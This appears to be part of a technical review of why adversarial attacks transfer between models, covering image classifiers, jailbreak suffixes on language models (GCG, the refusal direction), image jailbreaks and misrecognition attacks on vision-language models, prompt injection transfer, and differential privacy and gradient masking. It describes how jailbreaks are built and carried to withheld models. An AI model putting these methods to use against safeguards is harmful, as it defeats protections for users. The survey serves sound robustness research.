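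The central experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes:

1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. For each training photograph, choose a class t and perturb the photograph slightly until the classifier outputs t.
3. Replace the correct label with t. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, for example with pictures of dogs labelled as cats.
4. Train a new classifier on this set alone and test it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

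Ilyas and colleagues chose the replacement class t either at random or by a fixed rule that always assigned the same t to a given original class. They also ran the experiment on a restricted version of ImageNet.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random new label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
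| Perturbed, new label by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed rule is the harder test because if all the dogs are labeled "cat", a model that learned what dogs look like would call real dogs cats and get almost everything wrong. Guessing gives 10% accuracy, so the 43.7% result means that the perturbations contained information about the new classes that also applies to real photographs.

In the reverse experiment, Ilyas and colleagues made a training set that kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained model. Ordinary training on this set produced a classifier with considerable robustness, so the vulnerability depends partly on the data.

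"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" connects this with transfer by training five architectures on the fixed-rule set, which was made using a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples transferred more often to the architectures that learned more from this set. Five architectures are a small sample, but the result suggests a sharper test, in which a new model should learn nothing from perturbations that do not transfer.

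### Objections to the feature account

Nakkiran (2019) tested this in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* by making perturbations that pushed one network toward a wrong class while pushing ten others, with the same architecture but different random seeds, toward the correct one. He then tried the perturbed photographs on a newly trained network and repeated the relabelling experiment with them.

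| CIFAR-10, l∞ limit of 8/255 | Ordinary PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked network gives the chosen class | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| New network gives the chosen class | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Accuracy on real photographs after training on the relabelled set | 23.7% | 2.5% |

With l2 perturbations, the transfer rate fell from 82.5% to 1.7%. Nakkiran concluded that some adversarial examples are bugs specific to one model and give no information about the data.

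He also showed that a model can be fragile when the data contain no fragile pattern. His images were all black or all white, with some pixel noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. With pixel values from −1 to 1, a simple linear classifier could withstand changes of 0.9 in every pixel. But a network trained until it fitted almost all of its 10,000 images, including those with wrong labels, gave a different answer on nearly every test image after changes of 0.01.

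In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features, and that Nakkiran's perturbations fitted the trend across their five architectures, since the perturbations did not transfer and a new model learned nothing useful from them. Nakkiran's results therefore support the feature account of transfer. Someone using the published classifier to attack the neighbour's withheld one needs weaknesses that both models share, whereas quirks of the published model help only in attacking that model itself.

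Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, questioned the random-label result because perturbing an image toward a random class can also add faint robust features, which a new model could learn from. A linear model that used only robust features reached 23.5% accuracy on real photographs after training on the random-label set, but 6.81%, which is worse than guessing, after training on the fixed-rule set. The 43.7% from the fixed-rule experiment is therefore much better evidence for non-robust features than the higher figure from the random-label experiment.

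Eric Wallace suggested that the new classifier was merely picking up what the old one had learned, through the labels the old one assigned. Engstrom and colleagues answered that the experiment also works when the two have different architectures, so the new model cannot be copying weights. They argued that it must be learning features from the old model, and that only features that occur in real photographs could produce the accuracy they measured. In that sense, Wallace's explanation is very close to their own.

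*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) raised a broader objection. If non-robust features are as useful as ordinary ones, they should also help models that learn in other ways, such as without labels. The paper found that they are useful only within one style of learning and that attacks transfer poorly between styles. This narrows the claim, but attacks could still transfer between two hospitals' models if both are classifiers trained on labelled X-rays.

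The results for robust source models are harder to explain by non-robust features alone. Adversarial training teaches a model to ignore these features, so it should make the model a worse source if transfer depended only on them. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) found that slightly robust sources produced more transferable examples than ordinary ones, with the largest gains in targeted attacks, but that making the source still more robust reduced transfer again. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) also found that adversarially trained sources transfer better, which it attributes to their reliance on recognisable parts of objects that many other models also use.

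Features that people can see therefore account for some of the transfer. Part of the conflict may come from definitions, since whether a feature is robust depends on γ. A source model trained to withstand very small perturbations drops the most fragile features but keeps somewhat sturdier ones, which a larger perturbation can still reverse. This would also explain why a slightly robust source model helps the attacker more than a highly robust one.

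### Shared directions and a counter-example

*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) approaches the question through geometry. A small perturbation has the most effect along the gradient, but perturbations in other directions may also fool the model. If fooling the model takes only a fraction α of the effect a perturbation would have along the gradient, up to 1/α² mutually perpendicular directions are strong enough. With α = 0.2, that is up to 25 directions.

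For two fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits, an average of 44.28 perpendicular directions per image fooled the source network, and 24.87 of those also fooled the target network. The perturbations had an l2 norm of up to 5. Random combinations of the directions fooled the source in 99% of cases and the target in 89%. For two convolutional networks, only 2.24 of 15.18 directions transferred, though random combinations still fooled the target in 63% of cases.

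They also measured the distance from an image to each model's decision boundary, where the model's answer changes. In the adversarial direction, the source model's boundary was on average 1.64 away in l2 norm, and the target model's boundary was only 0.32 from the source's. A perturbation that just crosses the source's boundary can therefore fall short of the target's, but making it about a fifth longer is usually enough to cross both. This explains why Szegedy and colleagues' smallest perturbations transferred poorly and the enlarged ones transferred well.

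Adversarial training of the target increased the gap between the decision boundaries only to 0.63. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the defence hardly moves the boundary and mostly makes the gradients less useful to an attacker. That was true of their digit classifier, but Djilani and colleagues found much lower transfer rates against a robust model from 2020, which suggests that later forms of adversarial training move the boundary further.

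Sometimes an attacker needs no source model. Tramèr and colleagues computed the average image of a 3 and of a 7, then moved each test image an l2 distance of 4 in the direction from its own class's average to the other's. The digits remained easy to read.

| Model | Accuracy on original digits | Accuracy on shifted digits |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
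| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

A quadratic model uses products of pairs of pixels as well as single pixels. Tramèr and colleagues proved that, on this task, every accurate linear or quadratic model is vulnerable to the shift, so the data alone guarantee some transfer between such models.

Two accurate but vulnerable models for the same task do not always share adversarial examples, as Tramèr and colleagues showed with a counter-example. They trained a linear and a quadratic model on 3s and 7s, and more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between the two. Then they added a mark to two pixels in the centre of every image. The two pixels had opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7. Neither pixel reveals the class by itself, so the linear model could not use the mark. The quadratic model could, because the product of the two pixels gives the class perfectly.

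Both models remained easy to fool, but ordinary FGSM examples fooled only the linear model, and altering the signs of the central pixels fooled only the quadratic one. An attacker who wanted to fool both had to combine the two perturbations. Adversarial examples therefore do not always transfer between fragile models, even when the models have the same inputs and task. The mark was artificial, though, and Tramèr and colleagues left open whether any real dataset has this property.

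A neural network can represent more features than it has internal dimensions if their directions overlap, an arrangement called superposition. Changing one feature then also disturbs others, and *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) describes how attacks exploit this. If v_i is the internal direction of feature i, the best change to that feature for moving an input from class j to class k is proportional to v_i · (v_k − v_j). Rotating all the directions together doesn't change these products, so two models whose internal directions differ only by a rotation have the same best attacks.

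In the paper's experiments, pairs of models trained with different seeds shared 98% of attacks when all the features in the data were correlated, 33% when features were correlated only in pairs, and 5% when they were uncorrelated. On this account, correlations in the data lead separate models to arrange their features in the same way. Frequent transfer between models with unrelated arrangements would refute this, but the experiments found almost none. The account differs from the feature account, which emphasizes what models learn rather than how they arrange it.

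*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) compared perturbations of the image with perturbations added directly to a network's internal activations. The image perturbations fooled other classifiers almost as often as they fooled the source network. The internal perturbations also fooled the source network but mostly failed on other networks, and making them larger did not help. Only those added in the first layer partially transferred. The paper's theoretical bound implies that strong transfer of internal perturbations becomes exponentially less likely as the number of internal dimensions grows.

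The rotation argument explains both results. If two models differ only by a rotation of their internal activations, they respond to an altered image in the same way, but a fixed vector added to one model's activations points in an unrelated direction in the other. Two hospitals' classifiers could therefore look different internally and still have the same adversarial examples.

### The same wrong answer or a different one

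In *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2023) divided successful transfers into "same mistakes", where the target model gives the same wrong class as the source model, and "different mistakes", where it gives another wrong class. Same mistakes were more common, but different mistakes made up what they described as a non-trivial portion, so an explanation based on shared features has to account for both.

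Their explanation is that two models can use the same non-robust feature differently. Suppose a perturbation adds a texture to a photograph of a dog. In model A the texture raises the score for "frog" by 2 and for "horse" by 1, and in model B it raises "frog" by 1 and "horse" by 2. If "frog" and "horse" start with equal scores just below the score for "dog", A will now answer "frog" and B will answer "horse". An untargeted attack succeeds on both models, but an attacker who wanted "frog" succeeds only on A. This is one reason targeted examples transferred much less often in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

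The explanation would fail if the perturbations that lead models to different mistakes mostly contained no useful features. Waseda and colleagues present evidence that these perturbations do contain useful features. Much of the newer work, including Wang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark, cannot settle the question because it counts any wrong label as a success, whether or not the models agree on it.

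### Shared pretraining

Models can also share features because they started from the same weights. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) compared detectors of artificially generated faces and found that transfer depended more on the pairing of source and target than on either model or the attack alone. Shared pretraining was strongly associated with transfer, but the importance of different similarities varied with the attack. A shared architecture mattered more for one attack, while shared pretraining and training data mattered more for a variant of Carlini-Wagner.

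The study didn't measure gradients or internal representations, so it doesn't show which of the explanations above is correct. Its results agree with earlier evidence that pretraining passes non-robust features on to fine-tuned models. It is still unclear whether the pattern holds across training seeds and for defended detectors. If it extends to medical images, two hospitals that fine-tune the same public base model could have classifiers with similar weaknesses even if their patients have little in common.

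## Transfer between language models and between models that read images

The attacks described so far alter pixels slightly, but a language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words and cannot be altered by small amounts. Attackers therefore often leave a request unchanged and append an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens chosen by a computer search. The suffix usually looks like nonsense to a person, and the perturbation size γ does not apply to it.

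An attack on an image classifier succeeds when the classifier gives a wrong label, whereas an attack on a language model succeeds when the model gives an answer that its developers trained it to refuse, which researchers call a jailbreak. Somebody has to judge whether an answer really complies with the request, so published success rates depend partly on that judgement.

### The transfer claim of 2023

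*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the search method that most later studies use. GCG looks for a suffix to the request that makes the source model likely to begin its answer by agreeing. It uses gradients to find promising token replacements, tests many of them and keeps the best. Zou and colleagues optimised each suffix on 25 requests and several models at once so that it would work on new requests and models.

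The source models were open Vicuna and Guanaco models. The table shows the percentage of 388 new requests that five commercial models complied with.

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Suffix made on Vicuna (better of two) | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Suffix made on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
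| Any of four suffixes | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

In the last row, the attacker gets four attempts per request, so the result overstates how well any one suffix transfers. PaLM 2 also produced eight answers each time, and one harmful answer counted as a success. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's output, which Zou and colleagues suggest as a reason for the higher success against GPT models. Running the search for longer eventually made the suffixes transfer less well, much as repeated FGSM overfits to its source classifier.

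*Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024) reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4. It found none to Llama 2 or Gemma, whose developers had trained them on people's preferences between answers. Suffixes also did not transfer between the Llama 2 chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. But two of the three suffixes made on those models produced no harmful answers even there, whereas Zou and colleagues had reported 84% success on new requests with a suffix made on the smaller model. Some suffixes may therefore have failed to transfer because they never worked on the models they were made on.

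*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) avoided that problem by counting only cases in which the attack worked on the source model, Qwen3-4B. Its attacks were prompt injections, which plant the attacker's instructions in material an AI agent reads during a task. The attack suffixes succeeded in about 22% to 36% of cases on other Qwen models, including one with 235 billion parameters. They succeeded in less than 2% of cases on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in at most 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The high rates of 2023 are therefore a poor guide to how well attacks built on a small published model work against current commercial models.

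### Suffixes and the refusal direction

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) investigated why some suffixes work more widely than others in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. For each of four open models, they used GCG to make 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, or 10,000 suffixes per model. They then tested each suffix on requests other than the one it was optimised for. Another language model judged the answers and agreed with human judges on 98.65% of a sample.

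Their analysis uses the refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues described in 2024. At one layer of the model, take the average internal activations for harmful requests and subtract the average for harmless ones. Adding the resulting vector v to the activations makes the model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes refusals of harmful ones less common. Let a be the activations for a request alone and a′ those for the request with a suffix. Ball and colleagues measured:

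- refusal connectivity, a · v, which is how strongly the request alone activates refusal;
- suffix push, a · v − a′ · v, which is how far the suffix reduces that activation;
- orthogonal shift, the length of the part of a′ − a that is perpendicular to v.

In an invented two-dimensional example, let v = (1, 0), a = (3, 1) and a′ = (1, 2). Then refusal connectivity is 3, the push is 2 and the orthogonal shift is 1.

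A regression then related these properties to jailbreak success. Each coefficient in the table is the change in the log-odds of a jailbreak when the property rises by one standard deviation and the other two are at their averages. The first four columns cover new requests to the same model, and the last covers suffixes made on Llama 3.2 and used against Qwen 2.5.

| Property | Qwen 2.5 | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3.2 | Llama 3.2 → Qwen 2.5 |
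|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) | −1.26 |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 | 1.34 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

For new requests to the same model, a one-standard-deviation increase in push multiplied the odds of success by 3 to 37. Similarity in meaning between the old and new requests explained at most 5% of the variation.

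The evidence on transfer between models is much more limited, covering only one pair. So few attacks transferred from Qwen to Llama 3.2 that no property had a significant effect. Ball and colleagues note that suffixes transferred better from Llama 3.2, which had stronger safety training, to Qwen. But Qwen was also the easiest of the four models to jailbreak with its own suffixes, so the difference may be due to the target rather than the source.

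Measuring a large push is also close to measuring success, because a model about to comply should show less activation along its refusal direction, so interventions are a better test of cause and effect. Ball and colleagues reworded each request in ten ways and found that wordings with higher refusal connectivity were harder to jailbreak, but the correlations were only −0.08 for Qwen and −0.18 for Llama 3.2. They also changed GCG to favour suffixes with a larger push. On Llama 3.2, the best of six settings raised success from 1.38% to 2.14% of 40,000 combinations of request and suffix, while two settings lowered it. Favouring orthogonal shift raised successes from 29 to 53 in 2,000, but the strongest setting cut them to 2. The properties therefore have some causal effect, but the changed search was tested on only one model, and the experiment does not show that it would help against an unknown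 target.

A language model uses attention to combine information from earlier tokens. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) also found that suffixes that work on many requests dominate the information reaching the last positions before the answer more than other suffixes do. Suppressing this effect at least halved the attack's success with little loss of the model's usefulness. The two findings are compatible, since a suffix could reduce the activation of refusal by dominating attention.

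### Image jailbreaks that did not transfer

A vision-language model answers questions about pictures. In a common design, an image encoder turns the picture into vectors, a connector converts them into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes the answer. An attacker can optimise the picture so that the model complies with harmful requests in the accompanying text.

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested whether images optimised to jailbreak one model also jailbreak others, using more than 40 open models. Every optimised image jailbroke the model it was made on, usually within 500 steps, and worked for many different requests. But images made on single models had little or no effect on other models, even those with the same image encoder or the same language model. Images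 made on eight models at once jailbroke all eight and no others, although Liu and colleagues had found that attacking several image classifiers together improved transfer.

Schaeffer and colleagues found transfer only between models that were nearly identical. They used another language model to score how harmful and helpful the answers were, and the attacked model's answers scored about 87.5%.

| Target compared with the attacked model | Score without attack | Score under attack |
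|---|---|---|
| Same starting weights, additional training data | about 15% | 40–60% |
| Same model after three passes over its training data instead of one | about 30% | about 40% |

A model that started from the same weights but had its connector trained separately at first was unaffected. Attacking eight near-copies together jailbroke most of the other near-copies almost as well as attacking them directly. The researchers suggest that images give the search so much freedom that it can always find one that works only on the attacked models. They do not claim that transferable image jailbreaks are impossible.

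### Attacks on inputs and attacks on internal activations

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* offers another explanation, extending its findings on image classifiers to language models and vision-language models. As before, two networks whose internal activations differ only by a rotation respond the same way to an altered input, but differently when the same vector is added to their activations.

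If the rotation is random and the vector is the best attack on the first network, the average size of its effect on the second network is about √(2/(πH)) of the original effect, where H is the number of internal dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions that is 1.2%, and the effect has the opposite sign half the time. This is a simplified model, because real networks differ by more than a rotation.

The paper also tested language models with soft prompts, which are vectors fed directly into the model instead of tokens. Soft prompts could jailbreak the model they were made on, though results varied widely with the random seed. They mostly failed on independently developed models. Text suffixes transferred better. The researchers made them on two vision-language models at a time and tested them, without a picture, on 14 others. Success rates ranged from 0% to 100%, and there was some sign that suffixes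 transferred better between models that shared a language model.

On this account, an image jailbreak behaves like an attack on internal activations because the language model receives vectors from the connector. No two vision-language models in the comparison had similar representations of the same test pictures at the connector's output. When the researchers optimised the vectors after the connector, using the language model alone, the attack transferred, so the connector seems to be the obstacle. But a picture is still an ordinary input, and the account lacks a way to predict which attacks on pictures will transfer.

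### Commercial models that misread pictures

Commercial systems are vulnerable to transferred attacks that change what a model recognises in a picture. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) made adversarial examples on three ordinary image classifiers and tested them on five GPT, Gemini and Claude models. These models recognised 79.2% of the unaltered pictures on average. The simple momentum attack lowered this to 74.7%, the best earlier attack lowered it to 56.8%, and the paper's own method lowered it even more.

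In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) made a commercial model respond to an image as if it showed something the attacker chose. They used PGD to alter a picture until several published CLIP models, which represent images and text in the same vector space, gave it a vector close to that of a chosen picture or phrase. In the tests below, the perturbation limit γ was 8/255 in the l∞ norm. One test used eight photographs of well-documented historical events, altered to bring their vectors close to that of the phrase "fake news", and another used 90 altered portraits of ten celebrities.

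| Model | Calls the historical photograph fake | Names the celebrity the attacker chose | Does not name the right celebrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% | 54.4% | 95.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% | 35.6% | 95.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% | 48.9% | 87.8% |
| GPT 5.4 | 67.5% | declines to identify people | declines |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% | declines to identify people | declines |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | not in this test | 22.2% | 84.4% |

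The researchers chose their pictures by hand, and pictures with prominent text were harder to use. With a larger γ of 32/255, they altered a photograph of an acne drug, which can cause birth defects, to resemble a prenatal supplement. GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three other models called it safe in pregnancy in all five attempts, but Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the drug and gave a warning.

In these attacks the language model works normally and answers honestly, but its answer is based on a misrecognized picture. Zhang and colleagues attribute the reliable transfer to visual representations that different models share. This suggests a narrower version of the input-space account, in which a misrecognition attack only has to change what the picture appears to show, and separately trained models represent that in similar ways. A standard image jailbreak must also produce vectors that make one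 particular language model comply, and those vectors depend on that model's connector.

Preliminary figures from *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) provide some support for the idea that shared encoders help attacks transfer. An attack on shopping agents succeeded in 82% of cases on a CLIP encoder, 52% on a close relative, and 39% to 45% on two encoders of other kinds. Against GPT-4o, the success rate was 13% or 16% with one source model, 41% with two, and 45% with four. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) attributes weak transfer in earlier methods to their use of only the source model's final layer, and reports higher success than those methods on 24 models, ten of them frontier commercial systems.

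A newer image jailbreak is harder to reconcile with the original account. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, report strong transfer from a single source model, in tests that included small or older models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Their method varies the picture at random during the search and rewards answers with the right meaning instead of exact wording. This favours robust patterns such as letters and shapes, which other models may interpret in the same way. If so, the result fits the narrower account. It also means that a model may still be vulnerable to image jailbreaks even if one search method fails to find any.

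A model that resists one attack may still be vulnerable to another. *PHANTOM* (2026) ran a fixed set of multimodal jailbreaks on 15 models. The attack that worked best on almost all of them largely failed on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which were particularly vulnerable to a different attack.

### Models fine-tuned from the same weights

Even attacks on internal activations can transfer if the models have a common origin. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* fine-tuned a Llama 3 model on three datasets and saved versions along the way, which gave 13 related models. Soft prompts transferred consistently among these models, whose internal representations had a cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models. An attacker could not send a soft prompt to a service that accepts only text, but could send a suffix, or a picture if the service accepts images.

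*One Leak Away* (2025) examines text jailbreaks when the attacker has a published pretrained model and knows that the withheld target is a fine-tuned version of it. Fine-tuning usually preserves much of the internal representation, so the paper treats the pretrained model as a natural source for the attack. It concludes that exposing a pretrained model increases the jailbreak risk for models derived from it.

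A hospital that publishes an image encoder or a vision-language model therefore mainly helps attackers make pictures that other models will misread, including models from unrelated developers. A published language model mainly helps them prepare suffixes against models in the same family, and the results for Llama 2 show that even this can fail. Soft prompts and most image jailbreaks work only on the model they were made on or its near-copies. If the neighbouring hospital fine-tunes its withheld model from the published weights, that model may be vulnerable to attacks that would fail against one trained independently.

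## Experiments in which differentially private training weakened robustness

Two early studies on handwritten digits found that DP-SGD often makes a model easier to fool, especially when the clipping norm C is high. A few private models appeared more robust than non-private ones, but in several cases only because the attacks relied on misleading gradients.

### Closer and more curved decision boundaries

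In *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets (2020) trained the same small network on MNIST twice, once with ordinary gradient descent and once with DP-SGD. The private version used a noise multiplier σ of 1.3 and a clipping norm C of 1, which gives ε below 5 at δ = 10⁻⁶. They attacked both networks with 40 steps of PGD.

| PGD limit γ (l∞) | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, DP-SGD |
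|---|---|---|
| 0 (no attack) | 99.14% | 96.53% |
| 0.1 | 80.44% | 60.89% |
| 0.2 | 10.15% | 4.36% |
| 0.3 | 1.00% | 0.23% |

The private model's lower starting accuracy does not explain the gap at γ = 0.1. Of the digits each model had classified correctly, PGD fooled the ordinary model on about 19% and the private one on about 37%. At γ = 0.3 both models failed almost completely, so little can be learned from comparing them.

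Boenisch and colleagues also estimated how far each test digit lies from the nearest decision boundary by treating the network as linear around the digit. The average l2 distance was 1.965 for the ordinary network and 1.654 for the private one. Slices through the space of images around a digit showed that the private network's boundaries were more curved, and the researchers describe its decision regions as smaller and more fragmented. A digit in a small region is close to being misclassified in more directions. Measurements at 100 test digits also showed that the strongest curvature of the loss was about 100 times as high in the private network, so the loss can rise far faster than the gradient at the original image predicts.

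Non-adversarial changes to the images also lowered the private network's accuracy. Over 31 kinds of corruption, such as blur and fog, average accuracy was 90.72% with ordinary training and 74.73% with DP-SGD. Altered brightness cut the private network's accuracy to 27.62%, while the ordinary network's accuracy was 96.71%.

On CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs, the private model reached 70.1% accuracy without any attack, compared with 81.3% for the ordinary model. Tursynbek and colleagues considered that gap too large for a useful comparison under attack and reported only curvature and boundary distances. The boundary distances were about 11% shorter in the private model. Their absolute values are doubtful, because the average l∞ distance is larger than the average l2 distance, which is impossible if both use the same pixel scale.

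More noise made the digit network easier to fool, and so did a higher clipping threshold C, which also raises the noise. With the noise held fixed, however, lowering C reduced robustness. A lower C clips gradients more strongly, which shrinks the training signal relative to the noise, so noise may be the main cause in both cases.

With C at 3 or more, however, accuracy under FGSM stopped falling as γ grew, and it levelled off at a higher value when C was larger. Tursynbek and colleagues took this to mean that privacy and robustness do not conflict in this setting, and suggested that noisy gradients help training find more robust solutions.

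### Attacks with and without gradients

Boenisch and colleagues checked such results with an attack that needs no gradients. They trained two small convolutional networks, a version of LeNet and a custom design, on MNIST for 50 passes over the data, with a learning rate of 0.05 and batches of 250. In each experiment, they attacked 1,000 random test digits that the model had classified correctly.

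The table gives results for two attacks. The Carlini-Wagner attack fooled the model on every digit, and the Carlini-Wagner distance is the l2 norm of its perturbations, presumably averaged over the digits. The Boundary Attack columns give the percentage of digits on which that attack succeeded within an l2 limit of 1 or 2. Changing every pixel of these images by 0.036 gives a perturbation with an l2 norm of 1.

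| Training | LeNet: Carlini-Wagner distance | LeNet: Boundary Attack, γ = 1 | LeNet: Boundary Attack, γ = 2 | Custom: Carlini-Wagner distance | Custom: Boundary Attack, γ = 1 | Custom: Boundary Attack, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.21 | 27.5 | 79.4 | 1.20 | 19.1 | 83.2 |
| σ = 0, C = 1 | 1.11 | 38.0 | 71.3 | 1.41 | 19.5 | 65.2 |
| σ = 1.3, C = 1 | 1.06 | 38.5 | 75.7 | 1.37 | 21.6 | 70.9 |
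| σ = 2, C = 1 | 1.04 | 36.3 | 76.7 | 1.31 | 22.6 | 72.4 |
| σ = 3, C = 1 | 1.01 | 40.9 | 76.3 | 1.24 | 26.0 | 74.1 |
| σ = 1.3, C = 3 | 1.03 | 41.3 | 81.3 | 1.17 | 26.6 | 77.6 |
| σ = 1.3, C = 5 | 0.93 | 49.7 | 82.1 | 0.80 | 51.3 | 94.2 |
| σ = 0, C = 10 | 1.12 | 41.2 | 77.9 | 1.38 | 17.0 | 71.7 |
| σ = 1.3, C = 10 | 0.83 | 57.2 | 89.3 | 0.45 | 86.9 | 99.9 |
| σ = 2, C = 10 | 0.63 | 65.2 | 94.7 | 0.29 | 98.3 | 100.0 |
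| σ = 3, C = 10 | 0.15 | 91.5 | 91.8 | 0.50 | 93.6 | 100.0 |

The rows with σ = 0 are for training with clipping but no noise, which gives no privacy guarantee but helps to separate the effects of clipping and noise. On LeNet with C = 1, clipping alone raised the Boundary Attack's success rate at γ = 1 from 27.5% to 38.0%, and adding noise hardly changed it. With C = 10, clipping alone gave a rate of 41.2%, and adding noise at σ = 3 raised it to 91.5%.

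The amount of noise that reaches the weights helps explain the difference. Over the 12,000 steps of each training run, noise alone would give each weight a standard deviation of about 0.03 at σ = 1.3 and C = 1, but about 0.66 at σ = 3 and C = 10. The gradients correct some of this noise during training, but there is much more to correct at the higher setting.

The four settings with σ = 1.3 have the same ε regardless of C, but on the custom network the Boundary Attack's success rate at γ = 1 ranged from 21.6% to 86.9% across them.

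With C = 1, the evidence of harm is mixed. The custom network had longer Carlini-Wagner distances after private training than after ordinary training, and the Boundary Attack succeeded less often at γ = 2. At γ = 1 and σ = 1.3, the attack succeeded slightly more often after private training (21.6% against 19.1%), but the difference is within the sampling error for 1,000 digits. LeNet was clearly easier to fool after private training at γ = 1 but slightly harder at γ = 2, so which of two models is more robust can depend on the perturbation size.

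PGD gave similar results on LeNet, where the ordinary model resisted the attack better than every private one. On the custom network, private models with σ = 1.3 and C of 1 or 3 did about as well as the ordinary model or better. With C = 10 and σ of 2 or 3, PGD at γ = 0.3 stopped improving after about ten steps and never fooled the custom network on all the digits. The Boundary Attack still fooled these two models on 98.3% and 93.6% of digits at γ = 1.

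### Gradient masking and its symptoms

Gradient masking, which hides adversarial examples from attacks that follow gradients, is common among proposed defences. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference that were said to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on masking, and new attacks broke six of those completely and the other partially.

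"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" describes three reasons gradient-based attacks can fail on a model that isn't robust: the gradients are missing or wrong, they vary because the model uses randomness when it answers, or they are too small or too large to use. DP-SGD adds noise only during training, so the finished model always gives the same answer to the same input. Gradients that are too small or too large are a more likely cause in privately trained models.

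Suppose a network has two classes and the right class leads by a score of m. The usual loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and its gradient is proportional to 1 / (1 + eᵐ). This factor is 0.0067 for m = 5 and about 10⁻⁸⁷ for m = 200, which 32-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds to zero. FGSM and PGD move each pixel according to the sign of the gradient, and the sign of zero is zero, so they leave the image unchanged. A network with very large weights can have such a lead on an image and still misclassify a slightly altered version of it.

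Boenisch and colleagues drew up seven symptoms of masking from the work of Athalye and colleagues and from *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019):

- A one-step attack such as FGSM beats an iterative attack such as PGD.
- An attack without the target's weights beats a white-box attack.
- An attack without gradients beats one that uses them.
- An attack with no limit on γ still fails on some inputs.
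- More iterations do not raise the success rate.
- A larger γ does not raise the success rate.
- Adversarial examples made on a similar model beat a white-box attack.

Athalye and colleagues add one more sign, that random perturbations fool the model where gradient-based attacks do not. In every case an attacker with more information or more freedom does no better, or even worse, which should not happen if the attack works properly. With pixel values from 0 to 1, for example, an attacker with γ = 0.5 can turn every digit into the same grey square. The model can give that square only one answer, so it will be right for about a tenth of the digits. If measured accuracy stays far above 10% at this γ, the attack has failed.

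A model can mask its gradients without showing the usual signs. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) describes a defence using random noise that passed all five checks proposed by Athalye and colleagues but failed against an attack that averaged the gradients over the noise. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree and explores ways to measure it without designing a new attack for each model.

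### Three models that looked robust

Boenisch and colleagues then looked for DP-SGD settings that mask gradients while keeping fairly high accuracy. They found three for the custom network.

| Training of the custom network | Boundary Attack, γ = 1 | Boundary Attack, γ = 2 | Carlini-Wagner distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 50 epochs | 19.1% | 83.2% | 1.20 |
| σ = 2, C = 5, 50 epochs | 95.3% | 99.7% | 1.34 |
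| σ = 2, C = 6, 40 epochs | 80.7% | 95.2% | 1.64 |
| σ = 2, C = 7, 20 epochs | 82.7% | 99.8% | 1.82 |

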